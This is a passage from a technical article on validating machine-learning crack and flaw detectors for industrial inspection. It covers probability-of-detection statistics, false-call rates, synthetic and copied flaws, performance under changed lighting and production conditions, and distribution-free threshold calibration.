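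Cropping, rotating or mirroring an image does not create a new crack either. Lindgren rules out resampling the same data unless the analysis uses statistical methods for correlated data. Xia and colleagues describe two such methods for sensors that stay attached to a structure and measure the same crack repeatedly as it grows. The simpler one uses only the length at which the sensor first detected each crack. The other fits a separate line for each crack and estimates how much the lines vary. Either method would suit repeated photographs of a growing crack, and in both the real sample size is the number of different cracks.

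Repeated images are still useful for measuring variation in a frozen model's results, which comes mostly from the camera, the lighting, the cleaning and the position of the part. Taking each part out of the fixture, putting it back and photographing it again captures this variation.

The test parts also have to be new to the model. The Department of Defense warned in 2009 that specimens should not become familiar to "the inspectors or inspection system". For a learned system, this means that no image of the test parts can be in the training or validation set. Flawed test parts are expensive, so factories reuse them. But once developers have retrained a model in response to the flaws it missed, those parts no longer give a blind trial.

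The owner must fix the decision threshold before the trial. If the developers choose it after seeing the results, they can pick the value that best suits those flaws. If the team doesn't yet know which threshold will be practical, the handbook allows it to work out the detection capability for a range of them. The team should then use a fresh set of flaws to confirm the threshold the factory adopts. Choosing among models creates the same problem. If a developer trains five versions that each detect exactly 90 percent of flaws, and their misses are independent, there is a 21 percent chance that at least one of them finds 29 flaws out of 29.

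A POD figure means little without the rate of false calls. Koshti and colleagues point out that an inspector who calls every site flawed achieves 100 percent detection. They suggest limiting false calls to 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. By the same arithmetic as for detections, meeting this limit in a hit/miss test requires 299 sound sites with no false calls. The handbook's minimum for a rate under 1 percent is 100 sound sites, but 100 sites with no false calls show with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 3 percent.

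The false-call rate also needs a unit, such as false calls per image, per hole or per part. If a disk has 60 slots and the model wrongly flags 1 percent of sound slots, about 45 percent of sound disks will get at least one false call. Comparing a model with an inspector is fair only at equal false-call rates, as Xia and colleagues note for inspection methods in general, because either can find more cracks by flagging more sound areas.

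These questions cannot be answered from scores on image benchmarks. A model that classifies every image as flawless is 99 percent accurate on a set in which 1 percent of the images show a flaw, but it detects none of the flaws. Even the share of flaws detected depends on the mix of flaw sizes in the set. The system in the worked example would find 99 percent of 3 mm cracks and 50 percent of 1 mm cracks. Kompanets and colleagues cite a case study by Wójcik and Żarski (2020) in which a crack-detection network reached about 90 percent accuracy on concrete bridges but classified most surface irregularities as cracks.

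A harder problem is that flaw size may predict a model's misses poorly. Size isn't the only influence on human inspectors either. In the weld images studied in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, the detectable flaw size ranged from 15 to 40 microns, largely because the thickness of the weld bead varied. A model may also miss a flaw because it has an unusual shape, lies in an unfamiliar place or belongs to a type that was rare in training. It may miss a larger flaw for the same reason.

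The logistic curve cannot describe such misses because it always approaches 100 percent for large flaws when b1 is positive. Suppose 3 percent of cracks look so unlike the training images that the model misses them at any size. A trial with 29 cracks has a 41 percent chance of containing none of these, and a trial with 60 cracks still has a 16 percent chance. If a trial contains none, the fitted curve would show the model finding nearly all large cracks. Analysts should examine each miss of a large flaw and check what the missed flaws have in common besides size.

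An experiment by Lindgren suggests that small training sets make such failures more likely. He trained a small neural network on synthetic data sets of 50 to 14,000 points, with different amounts of added noise. With the smaller sets, some results had errors far from the average even when the data contained no noise. He writes that in a safety application these outliers are equivalent to a large missed flaw. The data were not inspection images, so the size of the effect does not apply to crack detection, but the pattern is a reason to train a model several times and examine how much the versions differ.

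### Looking twice with the same model

Repeating an inspection helps less when both inspections tend to miss the same cracks. If two inspections each miss 10 percent of cracks, the probability that both miss a given crack is 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1) when they are independent and 10 percent when they miss exactly the same cracks. In between, it is 0.01 + 0.09 × r, where r is the correlation between the two results. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5 percent, more than five times the figure for independent inspections.

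Running a frozen model twice on the same file gives fully correlated results. A new photograph lowers the correlation because the light and angle change, but some correlation remains if the crack itself causes the model's errors. The Department of Defense lists "Repeated inspections improve POD" as a common misconception about statistics.

The repeat interval is half the time a crack takes to grow from the reliably detectable size to failure, so the crack is normally inspected twice in that period. If each inspection has a 90 percent chance of finding it, two independent inspections would miss the crack in 10 of 1,000 such parts, and two fully correlated ones would miss it in 100. The crack grows between inspections, which usually makes it easier to find, but growth helps less if something other than length caused the first miss.

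A trial can directly measure the correlation between misses on repeated looks at the same part. The team photographs every flawed part twice, removing it from the fixture in between, and counts the flaws that the model missed both times. If that number is close to the number missed in a single look, the second look adds little, and the money would be better spent on a different method, such as ultrasound after a camera inspection.

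### Trials of learned detectors

Few published trials of learned detectors meet all of these conditions. The most detailed recent one comes from bridge inspection. Kompanets and colleagues had 6,163 photographs that Dutch bridge inspectors took over several years. They trained a neural network to draw boxes around cracks and tested it on 239 photographs, kept out of the training set, in which marks on the steel gave the length of the crack.

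At a threshold of 0.01, the network missed 10 percent of the cracks and made false calls in 20 percent of the images. The fitted hit/miss curve has b0 = −1.890 and b1 = 0.858, with length in millimetres. By the formula above, the network finds half of all cracks at about 9 mm and 90 percent at about 117 mm. The team plotted 95 percent confidence bounds but did not state an a90/95 in the text.

They compared the network with two published curves for human inspectors. A 2019 trial by Campbell and colleagues gives an a90 of about 139 mm, and a recommended practice from the classification society DNV GL gives about 372 mm. By this comparison, the network does better than people for cracks shorter than about 150 mm and falls between the two human curves for longer ones.

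There are several reasons to treat the comparison with caution. The photographs came from inspections in which people had already found and marked the cracks, so the test excludes any crack that inspectors missed. The marks were also visible in the images, and the network may have learned to associate them with cracks. The team chose the threshold from the results on the test images. The bias is probably small because they set only one number and used 239 images, but a trial for approval should not allow it. They also did not match the false-call rates of the network and the human inspectors. They argue that a person can quickly dismiss the network's false calls, which is plausible for a bridge survey but does not make the curves comparable.

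Their analysis of image resolution is the most useful part for other industries. The low value of b1 means that a doubling of crack length multiplies the odds of detection by only 1.8, against 16 in the worked example with b1 = 4. Length alone therefore predicts this network's misses rather weakly. When the team added resolution, in pixels per millimetre of steel, the fit improved far more than chance could explain:

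ln(POD / (1 − POD)) = −3.446 + 0.881 × ln(length) + 1.058 × ln(resolution)

This formula gives an a90 of about 20 mm at 17 pixels per millimetre, about 160 mm at 3, and about 370 mm at 1.5. A certificate for a camera system would therefore have to state the flaw size and either the resolution or the camera and its maximum distance. For a second analysis, the team sorted the images into four bands of resolution and added copies at a half and a quarter of the original resolution, so that each band had at least 60 images. The copies show the same cracks again, so the bands contain fewer independent results than images.

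*Learning defects from aircraft NDT data* (Prakash, Nieberl and colleagues, 2023) claims a pass under the 29-of-29 rule. The researchers trained classifiers on 343 ultrasonic scans of Airbus A380 panels made from layers of aluminium and glass fibre. Of these scans, 99 contained a total of 208 flaws. The best classifier reached 99 percent accuracy in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest.

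The probability-of-detection (POD) test required 29 flaws in each size interval, and the researchers did not have enough. They made 145 more by rotating, skewing and mirroring images, then added 205 flaws from the existing set and 350 crops of sound material. They concluded that the classifier reached 90 percent detection with 95 percent confidence at a flaw size of 20 pixels.

That figure is weaker than it looks because the altered copies are not independent flaws, and the classifier had probably seen most of the existing ones in training. The paper gives no false-call rate for the POD test. Engineers would also need the 20-pixel size converted to millimetres to calculate crack growth. The misses included many folds smaller than 8 pixels, and the data had few examples of folds, which suggests that the kind of flaw mattered as well as its size.

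Prakash and colleagues also cite a 2021 neural network by Siljama and colleagues for inspecting stainless-steel welds, with an a90/95 of 2.1 mm. An engineer could use an a90/95 directly to calculate an inspection interval, after checking how many separate flaws it is based on and the false-call rate at the same threshold.

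## Simulated and manufactured flaws

Training and testing an image model require many different flaws, but a well-run factory produces few. Even in the four composite specimens made for *Interpretable Computer Vision for Defect Detection in X-ray Tomography*, sound image patches outnumbered flawed ones by about 36 to 1. The most dangerous flaws are the rarest. For example, there were 17 confirmed cracked blades in the United 328 investigation. Developers therefore add flaws from other sources, and the engineer who approves the inspection has to decide how much evidence those flaws provide.

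### Where flaw images come from

Developers can collect rejected parts, make flaws on purpose, copy real flaw signals into other scans, or create images with a physics simulator or an image-generating model.

Rejected parts contain real flaws, but only those that an earlier inspection caught, so testing on them gives little evidence about the flaws people miss. Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* that parts from nuclear plants may also be contaminated, which makes them hard to use.

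Specialist workshops can make flaws on purpose by cutting a thin notch with electric sparks, drilling a flat-bottomed hole to imitate a gap between layers, or growing a fatigue crack by repeatedly heating and cooling the metal. The maker knows the position and size of each flaw. Notches and holes are cheap, but their smooth faces return a different signal from a rough, tight crack. Realistic cracks cost more. A test piece usually suits only one inspection, and according to *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, a change of alloy often requires new specimens and a new trial.

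Software can copy a real flaw's signal from a scan and insert it elsewhere. A few test pieces can then yield thousands of images.

A physics simulator calculates how X-rays or sound would pass through a part containing a specified flaw, so developers don't need a real flawed part and know exactly where the flaw is.

An image-generating model learns from examples what real flaws look like and draws new ones. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) used 50 photographs of faults such as fingerprints and smudges to make 500 images of each of three fault types. A generated image comes without an exact outline of the flaw, so a second program has to trace it. *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* (Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann, 2026) reports that such tracing works for compact pits but fails on scratches that, like many cracks, are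 thin and faint.

Some developers use simple rules instead, such as pasting a patch of noise or texture into a photograph. *Anomaly Detection by Effectively Leveraging Synthetic Images* (2025) compares the two approaches. Rules give full control over the size and position of the flaw, but the resulting flaws are often simpler than real ones. Generated images vary so much in quality that developers need to filter them.

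### 105 simulated cracks and five inspectors

*Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, a November 2026 study from Iowa State University partly funded by the FAA, measured how well people find cracks in simulated X-ray images of a weld. The team used the XRSIM simulator to create 105 cracks with random depths, widths and positions, sampling more of them near the limit of detection. Each image contained zero to three cracks. All the cracks were open, broke the surface and were shaped like simple machined notches.

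The way images were displayed strongly affected how many cracks the inspectors found. The detector records about 65,000 grey levels, but an ordinary monitor shows only 256, and a crack may differ from the surrounding metal by about 70 of the detector's levels. The crack is visible only if the software stretches the right part of the detector's range across the monitor's. In early sessions the inspectors adjusted this setting themselves and missed far more cracks, so the team kept it constant and repeated the readings. The team also developed a mask that moves over the image to make the viewer look at every region.

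Five inspectors, two of them inexperienced, read the whole set twice, about a week apart and in a new random order each time. This gave 1,050 results from only 105 cracks. To avoid counting them as 1,050 independent trials, the team used a repeated-measures model. The model assumes that each reading has a threshold, the crack depth that the inspector would just detect on that occasion:

threshold = μ + crack effect + inspector effect + effect of this inspector with this crack + reading error

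The average threshold is μ, and the other terms are random amounts that raise or lower it. The crack effect, for example, stays the same whoever reads the image. An inspector detects a crack if it is deeper than the threshold. The team estimated μ at 33.4 microns and the spread of the other terms as follows:

| Source of variation | Standard deviation (microns) | 95% interval | Share of total variance |
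|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between cracks | 14.85 | 11.34 to 20.23 | 91% |
| Differences between inspectors | 4.12 | 1.64 to 16.05 | 7% |
| Repeat readings by one inspector | 2.09 | 1.17 to 3.57 | 2% |
| A particular inspector with a particular crack | 0.78 | 0.04 to 2.37 | Under 1% |

Together these give a total standard deviation of about 15.6 microns. Detection reaches 90 percent at 1.28 standard deviations above μ, so a90 is 33.4 + 1.28 × 15.6, or about 53 microns.

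Differences between the cracks therefore probably caused most of the variation. Both the thickness of the weld bead and the tightness of the crack mattered, and tight cracks were harder to see at any bead thickness. Inspectors also differed, and the typical thresholds of Inspectors 1 and 4 were about 6 microns apart. Only five inspectors took part, so the estimate of variation between them is imprecise, and the top of its interval is higher than the best estimate for cracks.

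According to the same figures, a second inspector reading the same image adds little. At a depth of 53 microns, where one inspector misses 10 percent of cracks, two inspectors both miss about 7 percent. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 1 percent. A new X-ray from another angle should help more, because the visibility of a tight crack depends heavily on its angle to the beam.

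The study tested only human inspectors. The researchers suggest that simulated images could also train and evaluate machine-learning systems that pick out regions for an inspector to check. If cracks vary as much in difficulty for a model as they did for these inspectors, a trial of a model should add new cracks before repeated images of old ones. But different cracks may be difficult for a model. It can process all 65,000 grey levels, so the inspectors' display problem need not affect it, but an odd texture that a person would ignore might. The variances would have to be estimated separately for each model.

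Errors in simulated X-rays could affect a model trained entirely on them more than they affect experienced inspectors, who also know what real X-rays look like.

### Copying real cracks into other scans

Researchers first used copied flaws, often called virtual flaws, to train human inspectors, and Virkkunen and colleagues later used them to train a neural network. They started with a stainless-steel pipe weld containing three thermal fatigue cracks, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep, and scanned it with ultrasound. Software compared the signal at each crack, point by point, with the signal from an area without flaws, and extracted the difference. It then inserted the crack signal elsewhere along the weld. It weakened the signal to imitate smaller cracks. The team produced 20,000 images this way for training and validation.

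Inserting a crack could leave a trace in the image, and a network might learn to find the trace instead of the crack. To prevent this, the researchers also used the software to copy unflawed patches from one place to another. Unflawed images then contained traces of copying too, so the network could not use the traces to identify cracks.

The team tested the network and three experienced inspectors on 200 new images, 86 of which showed a crack. The network found every crack, down to the smallest at 0.9 mm, and made no false calls. The inspectors' detectable crack sizes were 2.7, 3.0 and 5.6 mm, with 917, 36 and 2 false calls respectively. Because the network missed no cracks, the team had to add 30 artificial misses of zero-sized cracks before the software could fit a POD curve.

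The paper calls this "superhuman performance", but the test images contained copies of the same three cracks that the network had seen in training. If these count as three independent cracks, a perfect score shows with 95 percent confidence only that the detection rate exceeds about 37 percent. The researchers acknowledge that three cracks cannot capture natural variation and note that the ASTM standard requires 30. They do not expect the network to work as it stands for more general crack detection. Trueflaw, the company behind the copying software, also contributed the initial network and its training.

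Copying the signal from a real crack into data from a real weld is still a good way to train a model to find a known crack in many places, because both the signal and the background noise are real. However, it cannot supply a crack of a new shape.

### Models trained on synthetic flaws and tested on real parts

A model trained on artificial images usually does worse on real ones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) calls this the synthetic-to-real gap and attributes it to differences in objects, sensors, backgrounds and surroundings. The size of the gap varies greatly between studies.

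The best result among the aerospace examples comes from *Automated Ultrasound Data Processing for Defect Detection and Characterisation Through Machine Learning* (Tunukovic, 2025), a University of Strathclyde thesis sponsored by the aircraft-parts maker Spirit AeroSystems. Tunukovic trained several detectors on 300 simulated ultrasonic images of round, flat-bottomed holes in carbon-fibre panels, then tested them on eight scans of real panels. The best detector found 95 percent of the flaws, and almost all its reports were correct. Adding noise measured on a real flaw-free panel to the training images raised the detection rate to 96 percent. The usual industrial method, which marks areas above a fixed signal strength, found between 39 and 89 percent depending on the threshold, with many more false calls at the thresholds that found the most flaws.

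The real panels contained manufactured flaws, mostly drilled holes and inserts of Teflon or other polymers, so the result does not show how the detectors would handle damage that occurs in service. The test also counted a report as correct even if it overlapped the true flaw by only a quarter, which is reasonable for finding flaws but not for measuring them. Another detector missed some of the small rectangular inserts. Tunukovic suggests adding rectangular flaws to the training set, which contained only round ones.

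In *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap on reusable plastic boxes. They pasted artificial flaws into photographs of sound boxes and trained a classifier on them. The classifier scored 0.70 on real flaws. This score is the chance that it ranks a random flawed image above a random sound one, so guessing scores 0.5. Adding 10 percent of the real flaws to the training set raised the score to 0.88. On surface textures from a standard public benchmark, the same classifier scored 0.995 without any real flaws and 0.994 with them. A developer who had tested only on the benchmark would have concluded that real flaws were unnecessary.

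Anomaly detectors that used similar artificial flaws during training did better on the boxes, scoring 0.87 to 0.90. These detectors use the flaws only to learn where normal variation ends, and the team concludes that for this purpose the flaws apparently need only differ from sound material.

Mixing synthetic and real images works better than using synthetic images alone. In the scratch-detection work that Sinha and colleagues review, models trained only on rendered scratches performed clearly worse than models trained on real ones. Models trained on the rendered images plus half of the real ones outperformed models trained on all the real images. A second pipeline, *SynSur* (2026), generated 420 labelled images in about eight hours on a graphics processor. These could replace about half of the real images of small pits with little loss in performance, but adding them slightly worsened detection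 of scratches that the detector already found almost perfectly.

### The case for approving an inspection on synthetic flaws

An engineer who wants to qualify an inspection on synthetic flaws could argue as follows:

1. The simulator reproduces the signal that a real flaw of the same shape would give.
2. The simulated flaws vary in the same way as the flaws that occur in real parts.
3. The noise and background in the images are realistic.
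4. The model responds to the flaw and not to traces left by the simulation.

If all four hold, the detection rate on synthetic images should match the rate on real parts. The engineer could then test thousands of flaws at little cost. If any one fails, the synthetic rate could be too high or too low.

The Iowa State study reports two checks of its simulator. Predicted and measured film density agreed within about 2 percent over a range of aluminium thicknesses, and a simulated X-ray of a casting pore, whose shape came from a CT scan, closely resembled the real X-ray. Neither check covered a tight weld crack, where a few degrees of tilt can make an obvious signal vanish. In thick steel or nickel, scattered X-rays can make up about half of what reaches the detector and hide faint flaws, so accurate results for aluminium do not show that the simulator is accurate for nickel turbine blades.

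Simulators also trade accuracy for speed. Tunukovic used one that treats sound as straight rays and ignores scattering between the layers of a composite. It took less than two minutes on a case that took a fuller simulation more than two hours. The fuller simulation would have needed about 25 days of computing for all 300 images.

To check the simulated signal, engineers should take real flaws whose shape they have measured, simulate the same flaws, and run the model on both sets. The detection rates should agree, especially near the flaw size that matters. A few pairs are not enough, because a model that finds only 80 percent of real cracks still has an 11 percent chance of finding ten out of ten.

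Even a perfect simulation gives the wrong answer if it simulates the wrong cracks. The Iowa State cracks came from an assumed population of open cracks with simple shapes, but according to the study, real cracks from ageing are irregular. If the thresholds for real cracks varied twice as much from crack to crack as those for the simulated ones, a90 would rise from 53 to about 72 microns by the study's formula.

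*XCT-SAM* (Hasan, Rahaman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much artificial flaws can differ from real ones. The team trained a model to outline pores in 3D-printed metal using artificially generated CT scans, in which pores filled up to about 3 percent of the volume. In the real scans used for testing, pores filled up to 55 percent. The model scored higher on the real scans than the five alternatives tested, but the scores measure agreement with outlines generated by an image-processing rule, because the team had no hand-drawn ones.

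Engineers can check whether simulated flaws match real ones by cutting open or CT-scanning rejected parts and comparing the size, angle, width and position of the flaws. Wahyudi and colleagues propose a quicker test. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the test compares the directions in which synthetic and real flaws shift those numbers. On the plastic boxes, the directions were 73 degrees apart, close to the 90 degrees of unrelated changes. On the benchmark textures, where synthetic training worked, they were 42 degrees apart. The test still needs some real flaws and cannot reveal a type that nobody has seen. For example, engineers would probably not have thought to simulate the drilling damage in the Delta 1288 hub.

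Simulated images often have too little noise. *X-ray and neural network based in-situ identification of the melt pool* (2025) uses an X-ray simulator that produces the same image each time, then adds noise and blur. Adding too little makes flaws easier to find than in practice. Tunukovic instead measured the noise on a flaw-free panel and separated the part caused by the material's layers from the random part. That is a better method, but one panel represents only one set of conditions.

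Tempelman, Wachtor and Flynn (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Ultrasonic Weld Characterization*, trained a crack finder on simulated sound waves, but real scans were too noisy for it. They therefore used a generative model to turn each real scan into a clean one that resembles the simulations, and tried the method on a test weld with known flaws. The cleaning step could remove a faint crack or add one, so anyone qualifying such a system would have to test that step together with the crack finder.

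The assumption that simulated noise matches real noise is the easiest to check because the check requires no flaws. The engineer can run the model on many real flaw-free parts and compare its false calls with those on simulated flaw-free parts. The engineer can also insert simulated flaws into real scans so that the background is real.

A person looking for cracks will probably ignore a faint seam around a simulated flaw pasted into an image, but a network uses any difference between images with flaws and images without them. *Accelerating New Product Introduction for Visual Quality Inspection* (2026) reports that generated flaws showed colour shifts and visible seams when the researchers removed the final blending step. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026) warns that artificial flaws may teach a model shortcuts that do not correspond to flaws in use. A model that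 has learned such a shortcut scores very well on synthetic tests.

Copying flaw-free patches, as Virkkunen and colleagues did, is a good precaution. Engineers can also train a second network to distinguish copied flaw-free patches from untouched ones. If the second network can tell them apart, the copying leaves a trace that the inspection model could have used. The decisive check is to test the inspection model on unedited data from real flaws.

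### Training data and approval evidence

Synthetic flaws are easier to justify for training than for approval. If unrealistic training images produce a poor model, a later trial on real flaws will reveal the problem before anyone relies on the model. If the trial itself uses synthetic flaws, an error in the simulator distorts the a90/95 and the inspection interval based on it, and may go unnoticed until a part fails.

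Errors in simulated test images are harder to spot if the same simulator made the training images, because the model has learned from images with the same errors. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026) measured this effect with detectors that recognise industrial parts, not flaws. Two detectors trained on different sets of synthetic images both scored 99.3 out of 100 on synthetic test images, but 95.1 and 92.5 on real photographs. The synthetic test overrated both detectors and did not distinguish between them. Adding five real images to the training set raised both scores above 98.

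Adding more synthetic test images does not remove such an error. With thousands of simulated cracks, the a90/95 would fall almost to the a90, because the confidence bound accounts only for limited sample size, not for a simulator that draws from the wrong population.

*Annex 22*, draft guidance on artificial intelligence in drug manufacturing from PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, advises against generated test data and says any use should be fully justified. It also says that physical objects used in the final test should not have been used in training or validation unless their features are independent. The guidance was still being developed in mid-2026, when EMA, the EU's medicines agency, arranged a workshop on it.

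In aviation and nuclear power, simulation is most useful for deciding which real flaws to make. Engineers can run a model on thousands of simulated cracks, find the angles, depths and metal thicknesses at which it fails, and have realistic cracks made to match those conditions. They can also use simulation to estimate detection rates for flaw sizes between those tested on real parts. The Iowa State researchers say that a validated simulator could replace physical trials in suitable applications. Their results support using fewer physical specimens, but to justify using none, they would have to show that inspectors find real cracks in the same weld at the rate predicted from the simulated images.

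## Tests under changed conditions

A trial measures an inspection system with the lamp, camera and parts in use at the time. Production changes afterwards, while a frozen model stays the same. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. Human inspectors face the same changes, but they can notice that a batch looks odd and ask why, whereas a model returns a score for it as for any other batch.

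### How production moves away from the trial

Many changes alter the image of a part without making it less safe. For example, a technician fits a new lamp or camera, a worn cutting tool leaves rougher grooves, a new supplier's alloy has a coarser grain, or a coating reflects more light. Used blades also carry soot and dirt that differ from blade to blade. Any of these can affect how a crack looks and how often sound metal resembles one, so both the detection rate and the false-call rate can change.

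The mix of flaws can change even if the images look the same. The system in the earlier worked example finds about 74 percent of all cracks if 1 mm and 3 mm cracks are equally common, but only about 55 percent if a process change makes nine in ten cracks 1 mm long. The POD curve and the inspection interval based on it stay the same, but more cracked parts pass inspection. A new type of flaw is a more serious problem because the trial contained no examples of it, so the curve may not apply to it at all.

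The definition of a defect can also change. A customer may halve the maximum pore size it accepts, or engineers may learn that a mark they used to pass can start a crack. The images and the model's scores stay the same, but some of the parts the system accepts are now defective. Checking the images can't reveal this, so whoever changes an acceptance limit has to tell the people responsible for the model.

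Most published tests deal with changes in the image, chiefly lighting, background and viewpoint.

### Scores before and after a change

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind on aero-engine blades in *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift*. They photographed blades from a real engine and full-size replicas to make a dataset called AeBAD, then trained anomaly detectors on 521 images of sound single blades. They tested the detectors on four groups of images: the same conditions as in training, new backgrounds, new lighting, and camera positions that mirrored the original ones. The table gives the ranking score from the plastic-box tests as a percentage, with 50 equivalent to guessing.

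| Detector | Same conditions | New background | New lighting | New viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 75.2 | 74.1 | 74.6 | 60.1 |
| Reverse distillation | 82.4 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 71.9 |
| MMR, the team's own method | 85.6 | 84.4 | 88.8 | 79.9 |

PatchCore stores numerical descriptions of small patches from images of defect-free parts and scores a new image by its distance from the nearest stored patches. Reverse distillation trains one network to imitate another on defect-free images and uses disagreement between them as a sign of a flaw. MMR learns to fill in hidden areas of defect-free images.

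A new viewpoint lowered the scores of all three detectors, while new lighting appeared harmless and raised two of the scores. However, each group contained different photographs, so some of the variation may come from easier or harder blades.

Wang reused the single-blade photographs with a box around each flaw and tested supervised detectors on them. The score, out of 100, rises when a detector finds more flaws and falls when it makes more false reports. RT-DETR, a standard detector, scored 89.8 in the original conditions, 84.2 with new backgrounds, 79.7 from new viewpoints and 68.3 under new lighting. All seven detectors that did not adapt lost between 14 and 22 points under new lighting, the change that had seemed harmless to the anomaly detectors. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a change is safe for one type of model because it did little harm to another.

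Wang also tested the effect of a change in production batch, which every factory goes through, using images from real inspections of blades from three batches. RT-DETR, trained on one batch, scored 86.3 on blades from that batch and 75.2 and 77.3 on blades from the other two.

The MVTec AD 2 dataset comes closer to isolating the effect of lighting. It contains more than 8,000 images of eight products, including drinks cans, sheet metal and glass vials (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025, *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*). According to MVTec, the machine-vision company that publishes the data, one hidden test set shows scenes under regular lighting and another shows the same scenes under varied lighting. Teams submit their results to a server that holds the answers, which resembles a blind trial, although a team can submit more than once.

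In *SuperADD*, Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) compared their detector with older ones on both sets. The score measures how well the marked pixels match the real flaws, and 100 is perfect.

| Detector | Regular lighting | Varied lighting | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7 | 3.4 | 8% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4 | 8.0 | 48% |
| SuperAD | 47.8 | 43.2 | 10% |
| ISVL, best in the 2025 challenge | 53.8 | 51.4 | 4% |
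| SuperADD | 57.4 | 54.4 | 5% |

SuperADD uses DINOv3, a general vision model, and needs no training on the products. It only stores features from images of defect-free products, after randomly brightening or darkening the images by up to 20 percent. The newer detectors lose much less of their score than EfficientAD did. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that another older detector, MSFlow, lost 51 percent on a related score.

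The averages hide some severe losses. On drinks cans, SuperADD's score fell from 11.6 to 0.4. It often missed thin scratches on cans and sheet metal, the defects in the dataset most similar to surface cracks. The varied set also includes some lighting used in training, so the loss under entirely new lighting may be larger than the table suggests.

Scores on older benchmarks are a poor guide to results under changed conditions. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) retrained a leading anomaly detector and matched its published ranking score of 99.7 percent on the original MVTec benchmark. On the public part of MVTec AD 2, it scored 63.4 percent. The products in the newer benchmark are harder as well as differently lit, so the drop is not due to lighting alone.

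Their tests on the hidden sets separate the two effects better. The detector summarises each image as a few typical patterns, six by default. With six patterns, its score for outlining flaws fell from 34.5 under regular lighting to 28.5 under varied lighting. With one pattern, the score was higher and fell less, from 37.1 to 34.0. The original developers chose six because it worked better than one on the older benchmarks. These figures come from single training runs, but they suggest that a setting that suits clean data can make a detector less robust to changed conditions.

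Detectors built on vision-language models have the same weakness. In *SPARC*, Han, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested nine detector configurations on images taken under changed conditions. Four of them used CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with captions. On MVTec AD 2, these four had ranking scores between 51 and 63 percent, not far above guessing, while PatchCore, which uses an older network, scored 69. On the AeBAD blades, three of the CLIP detectors scored between 75 and 79 percent, against 64 for PatchCore. CLIP's broad training may have helped with the blades, but it did not make the detectors reliable under new lighting and on unfamiliar products.

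### Why a new lamp makes sound parts look flawed

A detector could fail under a new lamp because its features no longer distinguish cracks from sound metal. Fixing this requires a different model or a better image. The detector could also fail because it still compares each part with images taken under the old lamp, in which case it needs only new images of sound parts.

Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *Renormaly*, distinguished between these explanations with an experiment on *Robust AD*, a benchmark of real objects under changed lighting, pose and background. They used frozen detectors that, like PatchCore, compare each image with stored images of sound parts. Whenever a detector's ranking score fell by at least 5 points in a changed condition, they rebuilt its stored set from 16 sound images taken in that condition. They also gave the detector 16 extra images taken in the original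 condition, to control for the effect of additional data.

In those conditions, the detector with CLIP features had lost 45 points on average, and the one with DINOv3 features had lost 20. The new images of sound parts typically recovered 99 percent of the loss for CLIP and 95 percent for DINOv3, and even four images recovered much of it. Evidently the features still contained most of the information about flaws, and the outdated comparison set had caused most of the failures.

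Han and colleagues tested a different correction that used eight images verified as defect-free. It raised PatchCore's ranking score from 68.7 to 83.6 percent on MVTec AD 2, but only from 64.1 to 66.3 percent on the AeBAD blades. The correction works separately for each position in the image, so it probably suits products that always sit in the same place better than blades photographed at different scales and angles.

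Cao and colleagues prove that a change in conditions loses no information if it transforms all images in the same reversible way. Information is lost when the change varies from image to image in a way that resembles the difference between sound and flawed parts. A new lamp is often close to the harmless case, but soot on used blades is not, because it can cover a crack, and adding reference images will not reveal it.

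Some detectors instead adapt to new conditions without anyone verifying images. They train on new images labeled with their own reports, so their mistakes can feed back into training. Wang tested seven earlier methods that adapt during use, most of which learn this way. When lighting and viewpoint changed together, the seven methods scored between 24.5 and 51.4 on the harder set, while the same detector scored 59.3 without adaptation. Wang's own method, which discards uncertain labels and aligns general image properties, scored 75.8. Wang acknowledges that this method cannot recover flaws the detector misses when conditions change drastically.

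### Setting the threshold from sound parts

The ranking scores above do not depend on a decision threshold, so they can hide a rise in false alarms. Suppose the scores of sound parts follow a bell curve and the factory has set the threshold so that 1 percent of sound parts exceed it. If a new lamp raises every score by one standard deviation, about 9 percent of sound parts will exceed the threshold. The ranking score will stay the same because the scores of flawed parts will rise equally.

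Benchmarks rarely show how to choose a threshold for a factory. In *The Threshold Paradox*, Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi criticise the common practice of using test labels to choose it. A factory cannot do this because it does not know which future parts are flawed.

*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, from August 2026, uses a method that needs only sound parts:

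1. Freeze the model and collect sound parts that played no role in training, for example 150.
2. Score them all and rank the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the highest acceptable false-call rate, for example 10 percent, and the confidence required, usually 95 percent.
4. Set the threshold at the score with the rank that this choice requires, here the 142nd, and flag a future part only if it scores higher.

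With m sound parts and an acceptable rate α, the rank r is the smallest one for which

P(Z ≥ m − r + 1) ≥ 0.95

where Z is the number of sound parts, out of m, that score in the top α of all sound parts. Z follows a binomial distribution.

In the example, about 15 of the 150 parts should score in the top 10 percent, though the number varies by chance. The threshold, the 142nd score, is the ninth highest, so it is high enough if at least nine parts score in the top 10 percent. The probability of that is 96.9 percent. Using the sixteenth-highest score would leave exactly 10 percent of the calibration parts above the threshold, but the true false-call rate would exceed 10 percent about half the time. The method is called distribution-free because it works for any shape of score distribution.

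The acceptable rate determines how many sound parts the factory needs:

| Highest acceptable false-call rate | Threshold with 150 sound parts | Minimum number of sound parts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 142nd score | 29 |
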